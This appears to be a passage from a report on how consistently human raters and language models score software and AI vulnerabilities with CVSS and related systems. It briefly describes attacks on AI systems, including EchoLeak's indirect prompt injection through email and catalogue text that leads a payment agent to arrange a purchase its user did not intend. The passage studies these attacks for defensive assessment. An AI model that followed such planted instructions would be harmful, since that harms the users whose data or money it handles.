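Several CVSS questions have more than one defensible answer. To measure how often raters differ, Wunder and colleagues ran an experiment with 196 people who used CVSS at work. On some questions about common software flaws, they agreed barely more than they would have by answering at random. None of the flaws involved a language model, so the results apply to prompt injection and jailbreaks only by analogy. But the two questions with the worst agreement, User Interaction and Scope, are also the ones that affect EchoLeak's score most.

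### A survey of 196 working raters

Wunder and colleagues first asked experienced raters which parts of CVSS cause arguments. Three took part in a discussion and 18 in a trial survey. The researchers used their answers to choose which metrics to study, and picked Attack Vector, User Interaction and Scope. They set aside the other five metrics because those depend more on details that a short description leaves out, such as how a company has installed the software. Because the experiment tested metrics known to cause disagreement, its results don't estimate agreement on a typical metric.

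The main survey ran in the winter of 2020–21. Participants had used CVSS for 6.5 years on average. The researchers randomly assigned them to two groups, and each person scored four flaws from written descriptions. For six of the eight flaws, the researchers took an official answer on at least one of the three metrics from similar cases in FIRST's published examples. The other two were minor weaknesses, included to see whether participants would score them at all.

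Two of the six flaws were forms of cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run the attacker's code in a visitor's browser. In the reflected form, the victim has to click a link the attacker prepared. In the stored form, the attacker leaves the code on the site, and it runs for anyone who opens the page. Two more were drive-by downloads, where a malicious file runs code on the victim's computer. The last two were an SQL injection and a flaw in a banking app that allowed a man-in-the-middle attack, in which someone secretly intercepts traffic between two parties.

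| Flaw | Metric | Raters' answers (approximate) | Official answer | Finn's coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive-by download, Google Chrome | Attack Vector | Network 70%, Local 30% | Network | 0.33 |
| Drive-by download, Adobe Acrobat | Attack Vector | Local 60%, Network 40% | Local | 0.21 |
| Man-in-the-middle, banking app | Attack Vector | Network 60%, Adjacent nearly 30% | Network | 0.75 |
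| Reflected cross-site scripting | User Interaction | Required 76%, None 24% | Required | 0.25 |
| Stored cross-site scripting | User Interaction | Required 58%, None 42% | Required | 0.02 |
| Both forms of cross-site scripting | Scope | Unchanged 60%, Changed 40% | Changed | 0.04 each |
| SQL injection | Scope | Unchanged 60%, Changed 40% | Unchanged | 0.08 |
| Drive-by download, Adobe Acrobat | Scope | Unchanged 60%, Changed 40% | Unchanged | 0.04 |
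| Drive-by download, Google Chrome | Scope | Unchanged 60%, Changed 40% | Unchanged | 0.05 |

On a question with two answers, an even split gives a Finn's coefficient of 0, so a 58–42 split gives almost nothing.

The high figure for the man-in-the-middle flaw is misleading because Finn's coefficient weights each disagreement by the square of the distance between the answers. Attack Vector has four ordered answers (Network, Adjacent, Local and Physical), so the random variance is (16 − 1) / 12, or 1.25. For Chrome, raters split 70–30 between Network and Local, which are two steps apart. The variance is 0.7 × 0.3 × 2², or 0.84, and the coefficient is 1 − 0.84 / 1.25, or 0.33. If the same split had been between Network and Adjacent, which are one step apart, the variance would have been 0.21 and the coefficient 0.83.

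For the man-in-the-middle flaw in the banking app, most of the disagreement was between those two neighbouring answers. But by the simpler measure of how often two raters picked at random would give the same answer, it had the worst agreement of the three, at about 46%, compared with 52% for Acrobat and 58% for Chrome.

Raters disagreed about the drive-by downloads because the malicious file usually arrives over the internet, while the faulty program runs on the victim's own machine. FIRST's examples treat Acrobat as Local and Chrome as Network. The guidance behind this distinction is spread across several documents, one of which tells raters to choose Network if the victim could load the file from either the network or the computer's disk. Someone who had read only that part could reasonably score Acrobat as Network by mistake.

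Raters disagreed about whether visiting a page counts as user interaction in stored cross-site scripting, where the victim does nothing else. FIRST's examples count the visit, so the official answer is Required, but 42% of raters chose None. Agreement was significantly better for reflected cross-site scripting, where the victim has to click on the attacker's link.

The strangest pattern was in Scope, where about 60% of raters chose Unchanged for every flaw, whether the official answer was Unchanged or Changed. This suggests that many gave a habitual answer instead of distinguishing between flaws. One participant wrote that if you ask ten people, "you get 10 coin tosses". Most raters chose the wrong answer for cross-site scripting.

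NVD scores the stored flaw at 5.4. If a rater keeps NVD's other answers but changes User Interaction to None, the score rises to 6.4. Changing only Scope to Unchanged lowers it to 4.6. A rater who departs from the guidance on both gets 5.4 again because the two changes cancel out, so raters can agree on a score while disagreeing about how an attack works.

### The same raters nine months later

In autumn 2021, Wunder and colleagues asked participants to score some of the same flaws again. Of the 115 who had agreed to further contact, 59 replied. Each scored two flaws from the first survey, mixed with two they had not seen. The follow-up added no new information about the old flaws, but 68% of participants put at least one of them in a different severity category.

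| Flaw | Same category | Lower | Higher | Share that changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored cross-site scripting | 19 | 5 | 8 | 41% |
| Server revealing its software version | 21 | 5 | 6 | 34% |
| Drive-by download, Adobe Acrobat | 15 | 6 | 6 | 44% |
| Missing protection on a web cookie | 12 | 8 | 7 | 56% |

The 68% includes everyone who changed either of two ratings, so it overstates how unstable a single rating is. Of all 118 repeated ratings, 51 (43%) changed category. Some of these changes may have been small, since a move from 6.9 to 7.0 crosses from Medium to High.

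Ratings moved up 27 times and down 24 times, so the raters as a group had not become stricter or more lenient. A few careless people do not seem to account for the result either. About 40 of the 59 people changed at least one rating, which is the number expected from how often the rating for each flaw changed if changing one rating made a person no more likely to change the other.

Disagreement between raters is harder to interpret when each rater's own scores vary from day to day. If two analysts rank prompt injection and data poisoning in opposite orders, they may hold different views about the attacks, or each might have ranked them differently on another day. A team can find out which by asking both analysts to score the attacks again some months later.

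### Experience and the rulebook

In Wunder and colleagues' survey, the strongest predictor of how often a rater gave the official CVSS answer was their score on a short test of seven cases that the documentation covers. Raters who said they consulted the official documents while scoring also did better, by about 0.4 standard deviations. Years of using CVSS, attendance at FIRST's training courses, and raters' opinions of their own knowledge of the documents did not predict performance. All the personal factors together explained only about 12% of the variation between raters.

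Over 30% of participants had never opened the documentation, and only about a quarter used it when scoring. Reading it might well improve agreement, but a survey can't establish that, because careful people may both read the guidance and score more carefully. The measure also favoured people who looked up FIRST's guidance, because an answer counted as correct if it matched that guidance.

Allodi, Cremonini and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the accuracy of software vulnerability assessments*, came to a different conclusion about experience. They recruited 73 people: 35 computer science students with no security training, 19 students who had specialised in security, and 19 security professionals with a median of six years in the field. After an introductory seminar, each had 90 minutes to score 30 flaws with CVSS version 3. They compared the answers with those of the FIRST group that maintains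 CVSS, leaving out the metric Scope because even that group was debating how to answer it.

Both the professionals and the security students made fewer errors than the untrained students on most metrics. But the professionals clearly outperformed the security students only on User Interaction, where their odds of error were about 60% lower. Allodi and colleagues suggest that practical experience helps with scoring this metric, for example because professionals know when a program will show its user a warning.

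Among the professionals, each additional year in security reduced the odds of error by 14% on User Interaction and by 20% on Privileges Required, but had no clear effect on the other five metrics. Only 13 of the 19 professionals described their background, so this finding is based on few people. Knowledge of attack techniques roughly halved the odds of error on Attack Vector and Attack Complexity.

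The two experiments measured different kinds of experience, which may explain the conflict. Allodi and colleagues counted years in security among people who had never scored with CVSS version 3, while Wunder and colleagues counted years of using CVSS among people who already scored flaws regularly. General knowledge of attacks could help a newcomer, but a regular scorer who has misread Scope can repeat the mistake for years. Neither result supports choosing raters by seniority alone.

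An older and larger experiment points to the same general problem. Wunder and colleagues report that Holm and Afridi had 384 participants score flaws with CVSS version 2 in 2015, and that 38% of the ratings fell in a different severity category from NVD's. Each participant scored three flaws that everyone received and seven drawn at random from NVD. The 38% measures disagreement with NVD, not among the participants, so NVD's own errors could explain some of it.

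### Scores that organisations publish

Organisations that publish scores often know much more about a flaw than people in a survey, who work from a paragraph of text, and they have more at stake because customers act on the scores. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (Zhang, Massacci and Zhang, 2026) compares NVD's answers with those of the software vendors, researchers and other bodies authorised to issue CVE numbers. Its data include 44,180 flaws that both NVD and one of these bodies had scored with CVSS version 3.1.

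For 194 of the 266 bodies (73%), the body and NVD disagreed on at least one of the eight metrics for the median flaw. The resulting scores differed for 26,931 of the 43,997 flaws (61%) in the researchers' statistical analysis. Agreement varied greatly by body. Oracle's answers were close to NVD's, while VulDB, a vulnerability database, typically differed from NVD on three metrics.

Zhang and colleagues identify Attack Complexity, User Interaction and the impact metrics as the main sources of disagreement. Wunder and colleagues left two of those three out of their analysis, so disagreement also affects metrics outside their analysis. The dispute over page visits also appears in published scores. Members of FIRST's CVSS group discussed User Interaction over several meetings after version 4.0 came out, and cross-site scripting is one of the cases that remained ambiguous.

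Organisations can also be inconsistent in their own scoring. The researchers looked for groups of Microsoft flaws with the same description, weakness type and affected product. Microsoft had given different answers within 75 of the 159 groups, and NVD had done so within 62. These groups contain different flaws, whereas the nine-month follow-up compared repeated ratings of the same flaw. Microsoft's descriptions often follow a template, so flaws that look the same in public may differ in ways that only Microsoft's engineers know about.

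NVD, six of the scoring bodies and seven other experts helped the researchers explain the disagreements. Often NVD's analysts had less information than the vendor, or the public description was too short to determine a metric's value. Some differences were legitimate. For example, the same flaw may be harder to exploit on one distributor's operating system because that distributor turns on a protection that another leaves off.

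Informed raters can disagree widely, as they did on a flaw in runC, a program that runs software in isolated containers. NVD and the software company Canonical rated Attack Complexity as Low, while Red Hat and SUSE rated it High. On Privileges Required, SUSE chose Low and the other three chose None. Zhang and colleagues then asked two analysts who had built a working attack. They chose High for Privileges Required because the attacker needs full administrative rights inside the container. The formula turns these answers into scores from 7.5 to 8.6. The analysts' and Red Hat's answers both score 7.7, although they differ on both questions.

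Disagreement appears to have fallen since January 2025, but the evidence is weak. By one of the researchers' measures, the share of bodies that typically differ from NVD fell from 48% to 16%. That measure counts a body's score as agreed when NVD publishes none, so the share would also fall if NVD scored fewer flaws.

Agreement is even lower between different scoring systems. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) applied four systems to 600 flaws that Microsoft disclosed between April and July 2024. Kappa between CVSS and each of the other three was within 0.01 of zero. Low agreement is expected because the other three are not designed to measure severity. They include the Exploit Prediction Scoring System and SSVC, which recommends how urgently to act.

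The choice of statistic made low agreement even more likely. Koscinski and colleagues divided the scales into bands before calculating kappa, which gives no credit for near misses, and most of the exploit predictions were close to zero. The rank correlations were somewhat better, but still weak to moderate. For anyone who needs a ranking, their most useful finding is that CVSS gave the same score to 198 of the flaws near the top of the list, so even raters who agreed perfectly on those scores couldn't use them to decide which flaw to fix first.

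### Why raters still use it

About three quarters of participants in Wunder and colleagues' survey agreed that CVSS was useful, and over 70% wanted to keep using it, although a large majority also agreed that scores depend on who calculates them. Several valued CVSS as a common language for telling customers how serious a flaw is. One participant liked the questions in CVSS but disliked the scoring.

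These views are compatible with low reliability. A vector can show that an attack works over a network and leaks data but does not stop the service, which can be helpful even if another rater would have answered one question differently. A ranking requires closer agreement between raters, because one changed answer can reverse the order of two attacks. The survey also recruited only current users, so it missed anyone who had stopped using CVSS.

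A better defence is that raters may be more consistent at work than they were in the surveys. Participants reported that about ten people are usually involved in an assessment, and 55% said that colleagues always or often review their scores. Raters in a company can also examine the software or ask the engineers who wrote it. The surveys removed all of these aids. Allodi and colleagues also found that most errors were only one step from the official answer and that the final scores were only slightly off overall.

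Adding raters to a vote helps only if most of them would choose the right answer. If nine people voted independently, with the survey's proportions, a majority would choose the official answer on User Interaction for stored cross-site scripting 69% of the time, up from 58% for one person. On Scope for the same flaw, the figure would fall from 40% to 27%. Discussion could do better than voting if someone in the group had read the guidance. However, published scores still differ often, even though the people who produce them have inside knowledge and review from colleagues.

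### A test on attacks against payment agents

In 2026, researchers measured how much people agreed when using CVSS 4.0 to score attacks on systems built around language models. Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) studied software agents that shop and pay on a user's behalf under a Google protocol in *Beyond the Mandate*. In one attack, a form of indirect prompt injection, text in a shop's catalogue leads the agent to arrange a purchase its user did not intend.

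Eight people from universities and industry scored 25 attacks between them. All eight scored the same five, and each also scored one of two batches of ten. For each attack, they answered the 11 base questions of CVSS 4.0 and ten more about the agent, such as how independently it acts. The researchers calculated a score under AIVSS, a scheme for AI systems that averages the CVSS score with the total for the ten agent questions. They measured agreement on the resulting severity category.

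Two raters put an attack in the same category 92% of the time. Of the 120 ratings, 111 matched the category one of the study's own raters had assigned beforehand. Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance agreement, was 0.80, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.52 to 0.98. Gwet's AC2 was 0.98, but it gave substantial credit to ratings in neighbouring categories.

This is much better than the agreement in the earlier surveys, but the figures are not comparable. Wunder and colleagues reported agreement on individual answers, while Aviv and colleagues reported only the category that 21 answers produced together. The Medium category is wide, and averaging lets large differences fall within it. If an attack gets 4 points on the agent questions, CVSS scores of 5.0 and 10.0 from two raters both lead to a Medium rating, at 4.4 and 6.8. The published figures don't show whether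 the eight raters agreed on User Interaction or split evenly.

Some of the agreement may be real and due to better instructions. Each rater practised on two examples, and the rubric stated which kind of loss each attacker goal involved. The questionnaire also specified the design of the system under attack. Wunder and colleagues' participants had to supply many of these assumptions themselves. A security team that wants consistent scores could copy this preparation with little effort.

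The result is less useful for ranking attack classes. Only 8 of the 48 attacks in the researchers' full catalogue reached the High category for any system design, so people who agree on categories may still disagree about how to order the other 40. The attackers' goals in the catalogue all concern payments, such as diverting money or exposing payment data. The catalogue doesn't include attacks meant to get forbidden text out of a chatbot, which is the case CVSS handles worst.

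### From web pages to assistants

The dispute over stored cross-site scripting closely resembles the one over indirect prompt injection. In both, an attacker leaves something harmful where a system will find it, and the attack starts when the victim does something ordinary. In stored cross-site scripting the victim opens a web page, and in EchoLeak an employee asks Copilot a question. FIRST counts the page visit as User Interaction, which suggests that the question should count too, but Microsoft and NVD both scored User Interaction as None for EchoLeak.

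If raters answered for EchoLeak as they did for stored cross-site scripting, 58% would choose Required on User Interaction and about 40% would choose Changed on Scope. If the two answers are also independent and everyone accepts Microsoft's other answers, about 17% of raters would reach Microsoft's score of 9.3, 48% would get 8.2 and 35% would get 7.1. The raters who got 7.1 would rank EchoLeak below the constructed poisoning attack if they scored the poisoning at 7.5.

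This is only an analogy, and agreement on EchoLeak could be better or worse. Raters who know the rule about page visits might also apply it to questions, which would increase agreement. But a visitor opens the page that contains the attacker's code, whereas Copilot chooses which emails to retrieve and the employee may never see the harmful one. That gives raters another reason to choose None. Version 4.0 has a middle answer, Passive, which Aviv and colleagues chose as the reference rating for the injection through catalogue text. They do not report how many of the eight raters chose it.

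The two minor weaknesses in Wunder and colleagues' survey raise a scoring problem similar to that of jailbreaks. One was a server that reveals which software version it runs, which does no damage by itself but may help an attacker find a way in. NVD scores it 5.3 by counting a Low loss of confidentiality. Without that loss the score would be 0, so raters face the same jump as with a jailbreak whose only possible loss is a Low loss of integrity.

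Only 9% of raters gave the server weakness a severity of None, and most rated it Medium. For the other weakness, a missing protection on a web cookie, 7% chose None. No more than 3% did so for any of the six ordinary flaws. Some raters said these weaknesses were not vulnerabilities and that a score of 0 was appropriate. One rater thought the server information was hardly sensitive but was unwilling to say so in the scoring because the result would be 0. Another chose Physical for Attack Vector, which was plainly false, to bring the score down to Low.

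People scoring a jailbreak might do the same. A rater who believes the attack is dangerous but gets a 0 from the formula has a strong incentive to find some loss of integrity. The score would then reflect what the rater already believed, and two raters with the same opinion could agree on the score even if the formula contributed nothing.

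## Fifty-six attacks scored by language models

Careful human scoring takes time, and raters often still disagree. In December 2024, Mansour Bahar and Wazan tried a faster approach by having three language models score 56 attacks on language models under CVSS and three other scoring systems. They concluded that the scoring systems barely distinguish one attack from another. Their data also show a more troubling problem for ranking attack classes, which is that each of the four systems put the classes in a different order, and under CVSS each of the three models ranked a different class first.

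### The attacks and the raters

The 56 attacks come from published research, eight for each of seven types. Two of the types are white-box jailbreaks, where the attacker can see the model's parameters, and black-box jailbreaks, where the attacker can only send queries. The others are prompt injection, model extraction, membership inference, poisoning and evasion. In an evasion attack, small changes to a text, such as misspellings, cause a model to misclassify it.

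The raters were OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3.2 and the search assistant Perplexity. Each answered every question in every scoring system, and the researchers averaged the three answers. They also read the models' reasoning and challenged answers they thought were mistaken.

Other researchers would sort some of these attacks differently. All eight "model extraction" attacks recover training data, personal details or prompts, and none copies a model. One attack on personal information appears under both extraction and inference. Virtual prompt injection counts as prompt injection, although it plants a backdoor.

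### DREAD, OWASP Risk Rating and SSVC

DREAD, which Microsoft developed, has five factors: damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. The rater scores each factor from 1 to 10 and averages the scores. One white-box jailbreak got 8, 9, 8, 8 and 6, for an average of 7.8. An average of 7 or more counts as High.

OWASP Risk Rating multiplies likelihood by impact. In the version that Mansour Bahar and Wazan used, likelihood is the average of eight factors, four about the attackers (such as their motivation) and four about the flaw (such as how easily someone could discover it). Impact gives equal weight to technical damage (to confidentiality, integrity and availability) and business damage (to finances, reputation, legal compliance and privacy). The published scores are roughly a tenth of likelihood times impact. The label, from Note to Critical, comes from a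 grid of likelihood and impact levels. Because the score includes likelihood, it is closer to a measure of risk than of severity.

Two of the likelihood factors appear to be scored in reverse. Skill is defined as the expertise an attack needs, so an attack that only experts can manage gets a higher likelihood score. Greater awareness among defenders also raises the score.

SSVC (Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization), whose designers include the CVSS critics Spring and Manion, produces a decision instead of a number. The version for suppliers asks:

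- whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, or has shown that it is possible
- how useful the flaw is to an attacker, which depends on whether the attack can run automatically and how valuable each target is
- whether the technical impact is partial or total
- whether the impact on public safety is minimal or significant

A decision tree turns the answers into one of four instructions for issuing a fix: Defer, Scheduled, Out-of-cycle or Immediate.

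### Four systems, four orders

Mansour Bahar and Wazan published a score for each attack. The following table averages those scores by attack type, except for SSVC, where it shows the number of attacks rated Immediate.

| Attack type | DREAD | CVSS 3.1 | OWASP Risk Rating | SSVC "Immediate" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box jailbreak | 6.83 | 7.71 | 2.84 | 6 of 8 |
| Black-box jailbreak | 7.23 | 7.04 | 3.35 | 6 of 8 |
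| Prompt injection | 7.13 | 7.14 | 3.45 | 7 of 8 |
| Evasion | 7.03 | 6.90 | 2.79 | 7 of 8 |
| Model extraction | 7.03 | 7.48 | 3.63 | 8 of 8 |
| Membership inference | 6.75 | 8.15 | 3.65 | 6 of 8 |
| Poisoning | 7.15 | 7.18 | 4.15 | 7 of 8 |

Black-box jailbreaks come first under DREAD, membership inference under CVSS, poisoning under OWASP Risk Rating and extraction under SSVC. Membership inference comes last under DREAD. Kendall's W for the four orders is 0.25, which is also the average for four orders chosen at random. Some of this disagreement is legitimate, since SSVC measures urgency and OWASP Risk Rating includes likelihood. But security teams that followed different systems would end up with very different plans.

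The DREAD order depends on tiny differences. Each type's average is computed from 40 factor scores, and one more point on a single score would tie prompt injection with poisoning. Reclassifying attacks has a larger effect. One poisoning attack plants documents for a model to retrieve, which NIST would call indirect prompt injection. If it swapped categories with virtual prompt injection, poisoning would rise to first under DREAD and prompt injection would fall from third to fifth.

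The CVSS order depends on whether attack types are ranked by mean, median or highest score. Evasion has the lowest mean, but its median of 7.5 ties for second with white-box jailbreaks and poisoning. Prompt injection and poisoning share the highest single score, 9.3, ahead of membership inference at 8.6. The published scores for three of the black-box jailbreaks are also wrong, because they don't follow from the published answers. Applying the formula to those answers lowers the average for black-box jailbreaks to about 6.5 and moves them from sixth place to last.

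Poisoning's lead under OWASP Risk Rating is more solid. Seven of its eight attacks are rated Critical, compared with two for prompt injection and none for either kind of jailbreak. Poisoning still ranks first when the two backward factors are reversed.

SSVC barely ranks the attacks, because it labels 47 of the 56 Immediate. Some of the answers behind those labels are hard to defend. The models rated seven of the eight evasion attacks as having a significant impact on public safety. Mansour Bahar and Wazan explain this by citing object detection systems, but all eight attacks alter text.

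### Disagreement between the three models

Mansour Bahar and Wazan report no statistic for agreement between the models, but their appendix lists each model's scores. The average CVSS scores by type are:

| Attack type | GPT-4o | Llama 3.2 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box jailbreak | 8.3 | 7.2 | 6.3 |
| Black-box jailbreak | 8.1 | 7.6 | 6.5 |
| Prompt injection | 6.6 | 8.7 | 6.5 |
| Evasion | 5.4 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
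| Model extraction | 6.6 | 7.9 | 7.9 |
| Membership inference | 6.7 | 8.4 | 7.9 |
| Poisoning | 7.7 | 8.4 | 6.3 |

GPT-4o ranks white-box jailbreaks first, Llama ranks prompt injection first, and Perplexity ties model extraction and membership inference for first. Kendall's W, which measures agreement between rankings, is about 0.2, while three random rankings would average 0.33. Three raters are too few to show that the models' rankings really conflict, but there is no sign of a shared ranking. Membership inference leads the combined CVSS table mainly because two models rated it highly and the third put it in the middle.

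Averaging hid these differences. For all eight white-box jailbreaks, GPT-4o rated the loss of confidentiality High and the other two models rated it None. The published rating is Low, which no model gave. On OWASP Risk Rating, GPT-4o scored indirect prompt injection 1.5, Perplexity scored it 3.7 and Llama scored it 6.6. The published score is 3.8.

Perplexity also gave conflicting ratings for the loss of confidentiality from one white-box jailbreak: None under CVSS and 8 out of 10 under OWASP Risk Rating. Mansour Bahar and Wazan noticed this and acknowledged that scoring the same attack in separate conversations can give inconsistent results.

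The researchers' interventions make the models' agreement harder to judge. Some corrected clear misreadings. Llama, for example, had scored User Interaction as Required because the attacker interacts with the model, but the metric is about people other than the attacker. In another case, GPT-4o gave two attacks identical scores, and the researchers asked it for objective and distinct evaluations. It then changed three scores. Asking for distinct scores adds to the variation that the study set out to measure.

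### Low variation as evidence against a metric

Mansour Bahar and Wazan judged each factor by how much its values varied among the eight attacks of each type. For numerical factors they used the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. The damage scores for prompt injection were 8, 8, 7, 7, 8, 8, 7 and 7. The mean is 7.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the coefficient is 0.5 / 7.5, or 6.7%.

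For factors with named answers they used entropy, where p is the share of attacks that received each answer:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Seven of the eight poisoning attacks had Network as their Attack Vector and one had Local, so the entropy is H = −(0.875 × log₂ 0.875 + 0.125 × log₂ 0.125) = 0.54. Entropy is 0 when every attack gets the same answer and 1 when two answers split the attacks evenly.

Most of the DREAD coefficients were near 10%, and 55 of the 56 attacks had Network as their Attack Vector. The researchers concluded from results like these that existing scoring systems are inadequate for attacks on language models.

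The conclusion doesn't follow from low variation alone. Nearly all of these attacks do work over a network, so rating 55 of them that way may be correct. Attacks of the same type also share a mechanism and should get similar scores. A system meant to rank types needs scores that differ more between types than within them. In the published data, differences between types account for 7% of the variation in DREAD scores, 16% in CVSS scores and 47% in OWASP Risk Rating scores. Sorting the attacks into types at random would give an average of 11%.

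DREAD fails this test, CVSS does little better than chance, and OWASP Risk Rating separates the types fairly well. So the researchers' complaint is justified for two of the three numerical systems, although the statistics they chose don't establish it. The three models could also separate the types consistently under OWASP Risk Rating and still put them in the wrong order.

A weakness of the coefficient of variation is that it rises as the mean falls. Among white-box jailbreaks, the reproducibility scores have a standard deviation of 1.32 and a coefficient of 17.6%. The OWASP scores for loss of availability have a smaller standard deviation, 1.12, but a coefficient of 55.9%, because their mean is only 2. The researchers also miscalculated one of the coefficients they single out, giving 21.06% for the reproducibility of prompt injection when the correct figure is 14.8%.

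To validate their method, Mansour Bahar and Wazan had the models score nine known vulnerabilities with CVE numbers from 2014 to 2019. The combined answers matched the official CVSS vector for seven of the nine vulnerabilities, and agreed with it on 66 of the 68 individual answers. Under SSVC, they matched the full set of recorded answers for only one vulnerability. The researchers attribute the differences mainly to changes since the original assessments, such as attackers losing interest in a flaw. Such changes could explain a different answer about exploitation, but not the three cases where the models disagreed with the record about technical impact.

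The models' memory is a more likely explanation for the gap. CVSS vectors for old flaws appear all over the web, so the models had probably seen these ones in training. *From Description to Score* (Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) later provided evidence that supports this. When CVE numbers were added to the descriptions of 1,000 flaws, accuracy rose sharply because the models used the numbers to recall published scores. The 56 attacks had no official scores, so the models' success on famous old flaws is weak evidence of how well they scored the attacks.

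Among other improvements, Mansour Bahar and Wazan propose counting how often an attack succeeds, including over repeated attempts, and adding more levels to metrics such as Attack Complexity. These two changes make sense whatever one thinks of the paper's statistics, because they would address gaps in the CVSS formula that exist even when every rater agrees.

### Larger tests of models as raters

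Since 2024, researchers have compared models' CVSS answers with official ones on a much larger scale. Jafarikhah and colleagues gave six models written descriptions of more than 31,000 flaws, without CVE numbers. GPT-5 did best overall, with 79% of its answers correct. The table compares GPT-5 with a rule that always gives the most common answer.

| Metric | GPT-5 correct | Most common answer correct |
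|---|---|---|
| User Interaction | 89% | 63% |
| Attack Vector | 88% | 73% |
| Attack Complexity | 85% | 84% |
| Integrity | 78% | 37% |
| Scope | 77% | 68% |
| Confidentiality | 76% | 45% |
| Privileges Required | 72% | 50% |
| Availability | 68% | 40% |

GPT-5's 85% accuracy on Attack Complexity is barely better than the 84% from answering Low every time. It improved much more on constant answers for the three kinds of loss, even though its accuracy there was lower. A vector is correct only if all eight answers are right. If errors on different metrics were independent, GPT-5 would get all eight right for only about 15% of flaws. The true figure is probably higher, because hard cases tend to produce several errors at once.

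In *Can LLMs Classify CVEs?*, Marchiori, Donadel and Conti (2025) tested classifiers that are simpler than language models. These classifiers turn a flaw's description into a list of numbers and learn from flaws that people have already scored. They did better than the language models on confidentiality, integrity and availability, which the researchers consider the more subjective metrics. The researchers suggest using the two methods together.

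Companies may not want to send details of an unfixed flaw to an outside service, so in *On Predicting Vulnerability Severity Using In-Context Learning*, Rodriguez-Cardenas, Lu and Gourley (2026) studied models that a company can run itself. They found that CodeLlama2-7B, a small model, could come close to the best cloud model at predicting scores from faulty code, provided the prompt tightly constrained the form of its answer.

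Results are worse when models read the reports that researchers submit to bug bounty programmes. Feng, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Narratives Mislead*, tested eight models on 240 such reports, each with a CVSS vector that the vendor and the researcher had agreed on. Prompting alone produced the correct severity level for at most 49.6% of reports, compared with 39.2% for always answering Medium. Further training raised one small model to 56.3%, but Feng, Li and Zhang had picked the training settings using the same 240 reports, so they treat that figure as optimistic.

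The effect of rewording the prompt depended on the model. GPT-4o stayed between 45% and 50% across four kinds of prompt. Mistral-7B, a much smaller model, ranged from 13% to 37%, largely because it often answered a different question when it had no example to follow. Jafarikhah and colleagues turned off the models' randomness wherever they could, so their results don't show how much the answers would otherwise vary between runs of the same prompt. Turning it off makes a model consistent with itself, which many human raters are not, but its answers can still be consistently wrong.

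All these tests used software flaws such as SQL injection, not jailbreaks or poisoned training data. Most of the models are also old. GPT-5 was the newest in the 31,000-flaw test, and companies have released much stronger models since, so today's models may do better than these figures suggest.

### Errors that models share

Combining raters helps when they make different mistakes. Jafarikhah and colleagues trained a second layer of classifiers to combine the six models' answers, using features such as how many models agreed. Average accuracy was 79.5%, compared with 78.6% for GPT-5 alone. The largest gain, on Scope, was about three percentage points.

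The gain was small because the models mostly failed on the same flaws, and a majority vote can't correct an error that every model makes. On Availability, all six models scored the same 28.7% of flaws incorrectly. If their errors had been independent, that would have happened for about 0.4%. GPT-5 scored 32% of flaws incorrectly on this metric, so for roughly nine in ten of its errors, all five other models were wrong too.

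Models would share errors partly because they read the same description and learned from much of the same public text. If the description leaves out what privileges an attacker needs, each model has to guess, and they are likely to guess alike. In some cases the official answer may be wrong, since NVD and the organisations that issue CVE numbers often disagree.

Shared errors can also come from misreading CVSS. Feng and colleagues found that the models overestimated severity in at least 45% of the reports with every prompt tested, and in 91% with the worst combination of model and prompt. The researchers trace this to three mistakes: treating possible damage as actual damage, treating severe damage as a change of Scope, and assuming the worst when information is missing. One report showed that a website let users change their email address without entering a password. A leading model inferred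 that an attacker could take over the account, which the reporter never claimed, and scored the flaw 6.1. The same model scored it 4.2 when given a version of the report that separated observed effects from the reporter's claims.

DeepSeek-R1 and a large Llama model made the same arithmetic error, giving 9.8 for a vector that scores 10.0. DeepSeek-R1 used a value it recalled from an official calculator, while Llama made up a numerical weight for Scope. Such errors are easy to avoid if the model supplies only the eight answers and ordinary software calculates the score.

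When Feng and colleagues included an example in the prompt, no model recognised more than one of the 25 reports whose true level was Low. The models rated the rest as high as more serious flaws, which would draw attention away from those flaws. These errors change the ranking, whereas overestimating every flaw by the same amount would not.

In the 56-attack study, all three models rated the loss of confidentiality as High for all eight membership inference attacks, and these ratings put the type first under CVSS. The models may share an error here, because the attack reveals only whether a particular record was in the training data. High is defensible if the record comes from a clinic and its presence reveals a diagnosis. For most records Low seems closer, and that one change lowers the type's average from 8.15 to 5.35, moving it from first place to last.

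## Severity rules written for AI systems

Microsoft has written rules to sort the flaws that outsiders report in its AI products. It rates membership inference as Moderate at most, even when the training data is highly confidential, while the same class ranked first in Mansour Bahar and Wazan's CVSS averages. OWASP has published another set of rules, AIVSS, which scores attacks on agents by starting from a CVSS score and adding points for what the agent can do. Under both sets, a single class such as prompt injection can receive very different ratings depending on what the attack achieves.

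### Microsoft's classification

Microsoft uses four severity levels: Low, Moderate, Important and Critical. It treats its tables as guidelines and also considers how easy an attack is. Its inference manipulation category covers attacks, including prompt injection, that change a model's response without changing the model itself. Its inferential information disclosure category covers attacks that work out secret information from a model's answers.

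Microsoft rates an injection Critical if it lets the attacker take another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, with no user interaction. It rates the same attack Important if the victim has to do something, such as click once. It gives no severity for an injection that only influences what the model writes. The severity of a disclosure attack depends on how confidential the information is.

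| Attack | Microsoft's ratings | What decides the level |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Important or Critical; none if it only influences output | Consequence and user interaction |
| Model theft | Low, Important or Critical | Confidentiality of the model |
| Reconstructing training records | Low, Moderate or Important | Confidentiality of the data |
| Extracting another user's input | Low or Important | Confidentiality of the input |
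| Membership inference | Low or Moderate | Confidentiality of the data |
| Jailbreak that produces harmful content | In or out of scope, with no severity | Context |
| Data poisoning | No entry | |

For highly confidential material, this gives a clear order: model theft, then reconstructing records, then membership inference. For public material, all three are Low.

The rule about clicks resembles one for ordinary software in Microsoft's *SDL Security Bug Bar (Sample)*, which allows a Critical server flaw to drop to Important when the attack needs user interaction. EchoLeak's level therefore depends on whether an employee's routine question to Copilot counts as interaction. The answer moves the flaw by one level on a scale of only four. In Wunder and colleagues' survey, raters split 58 to 42 on a similar question about web pages.

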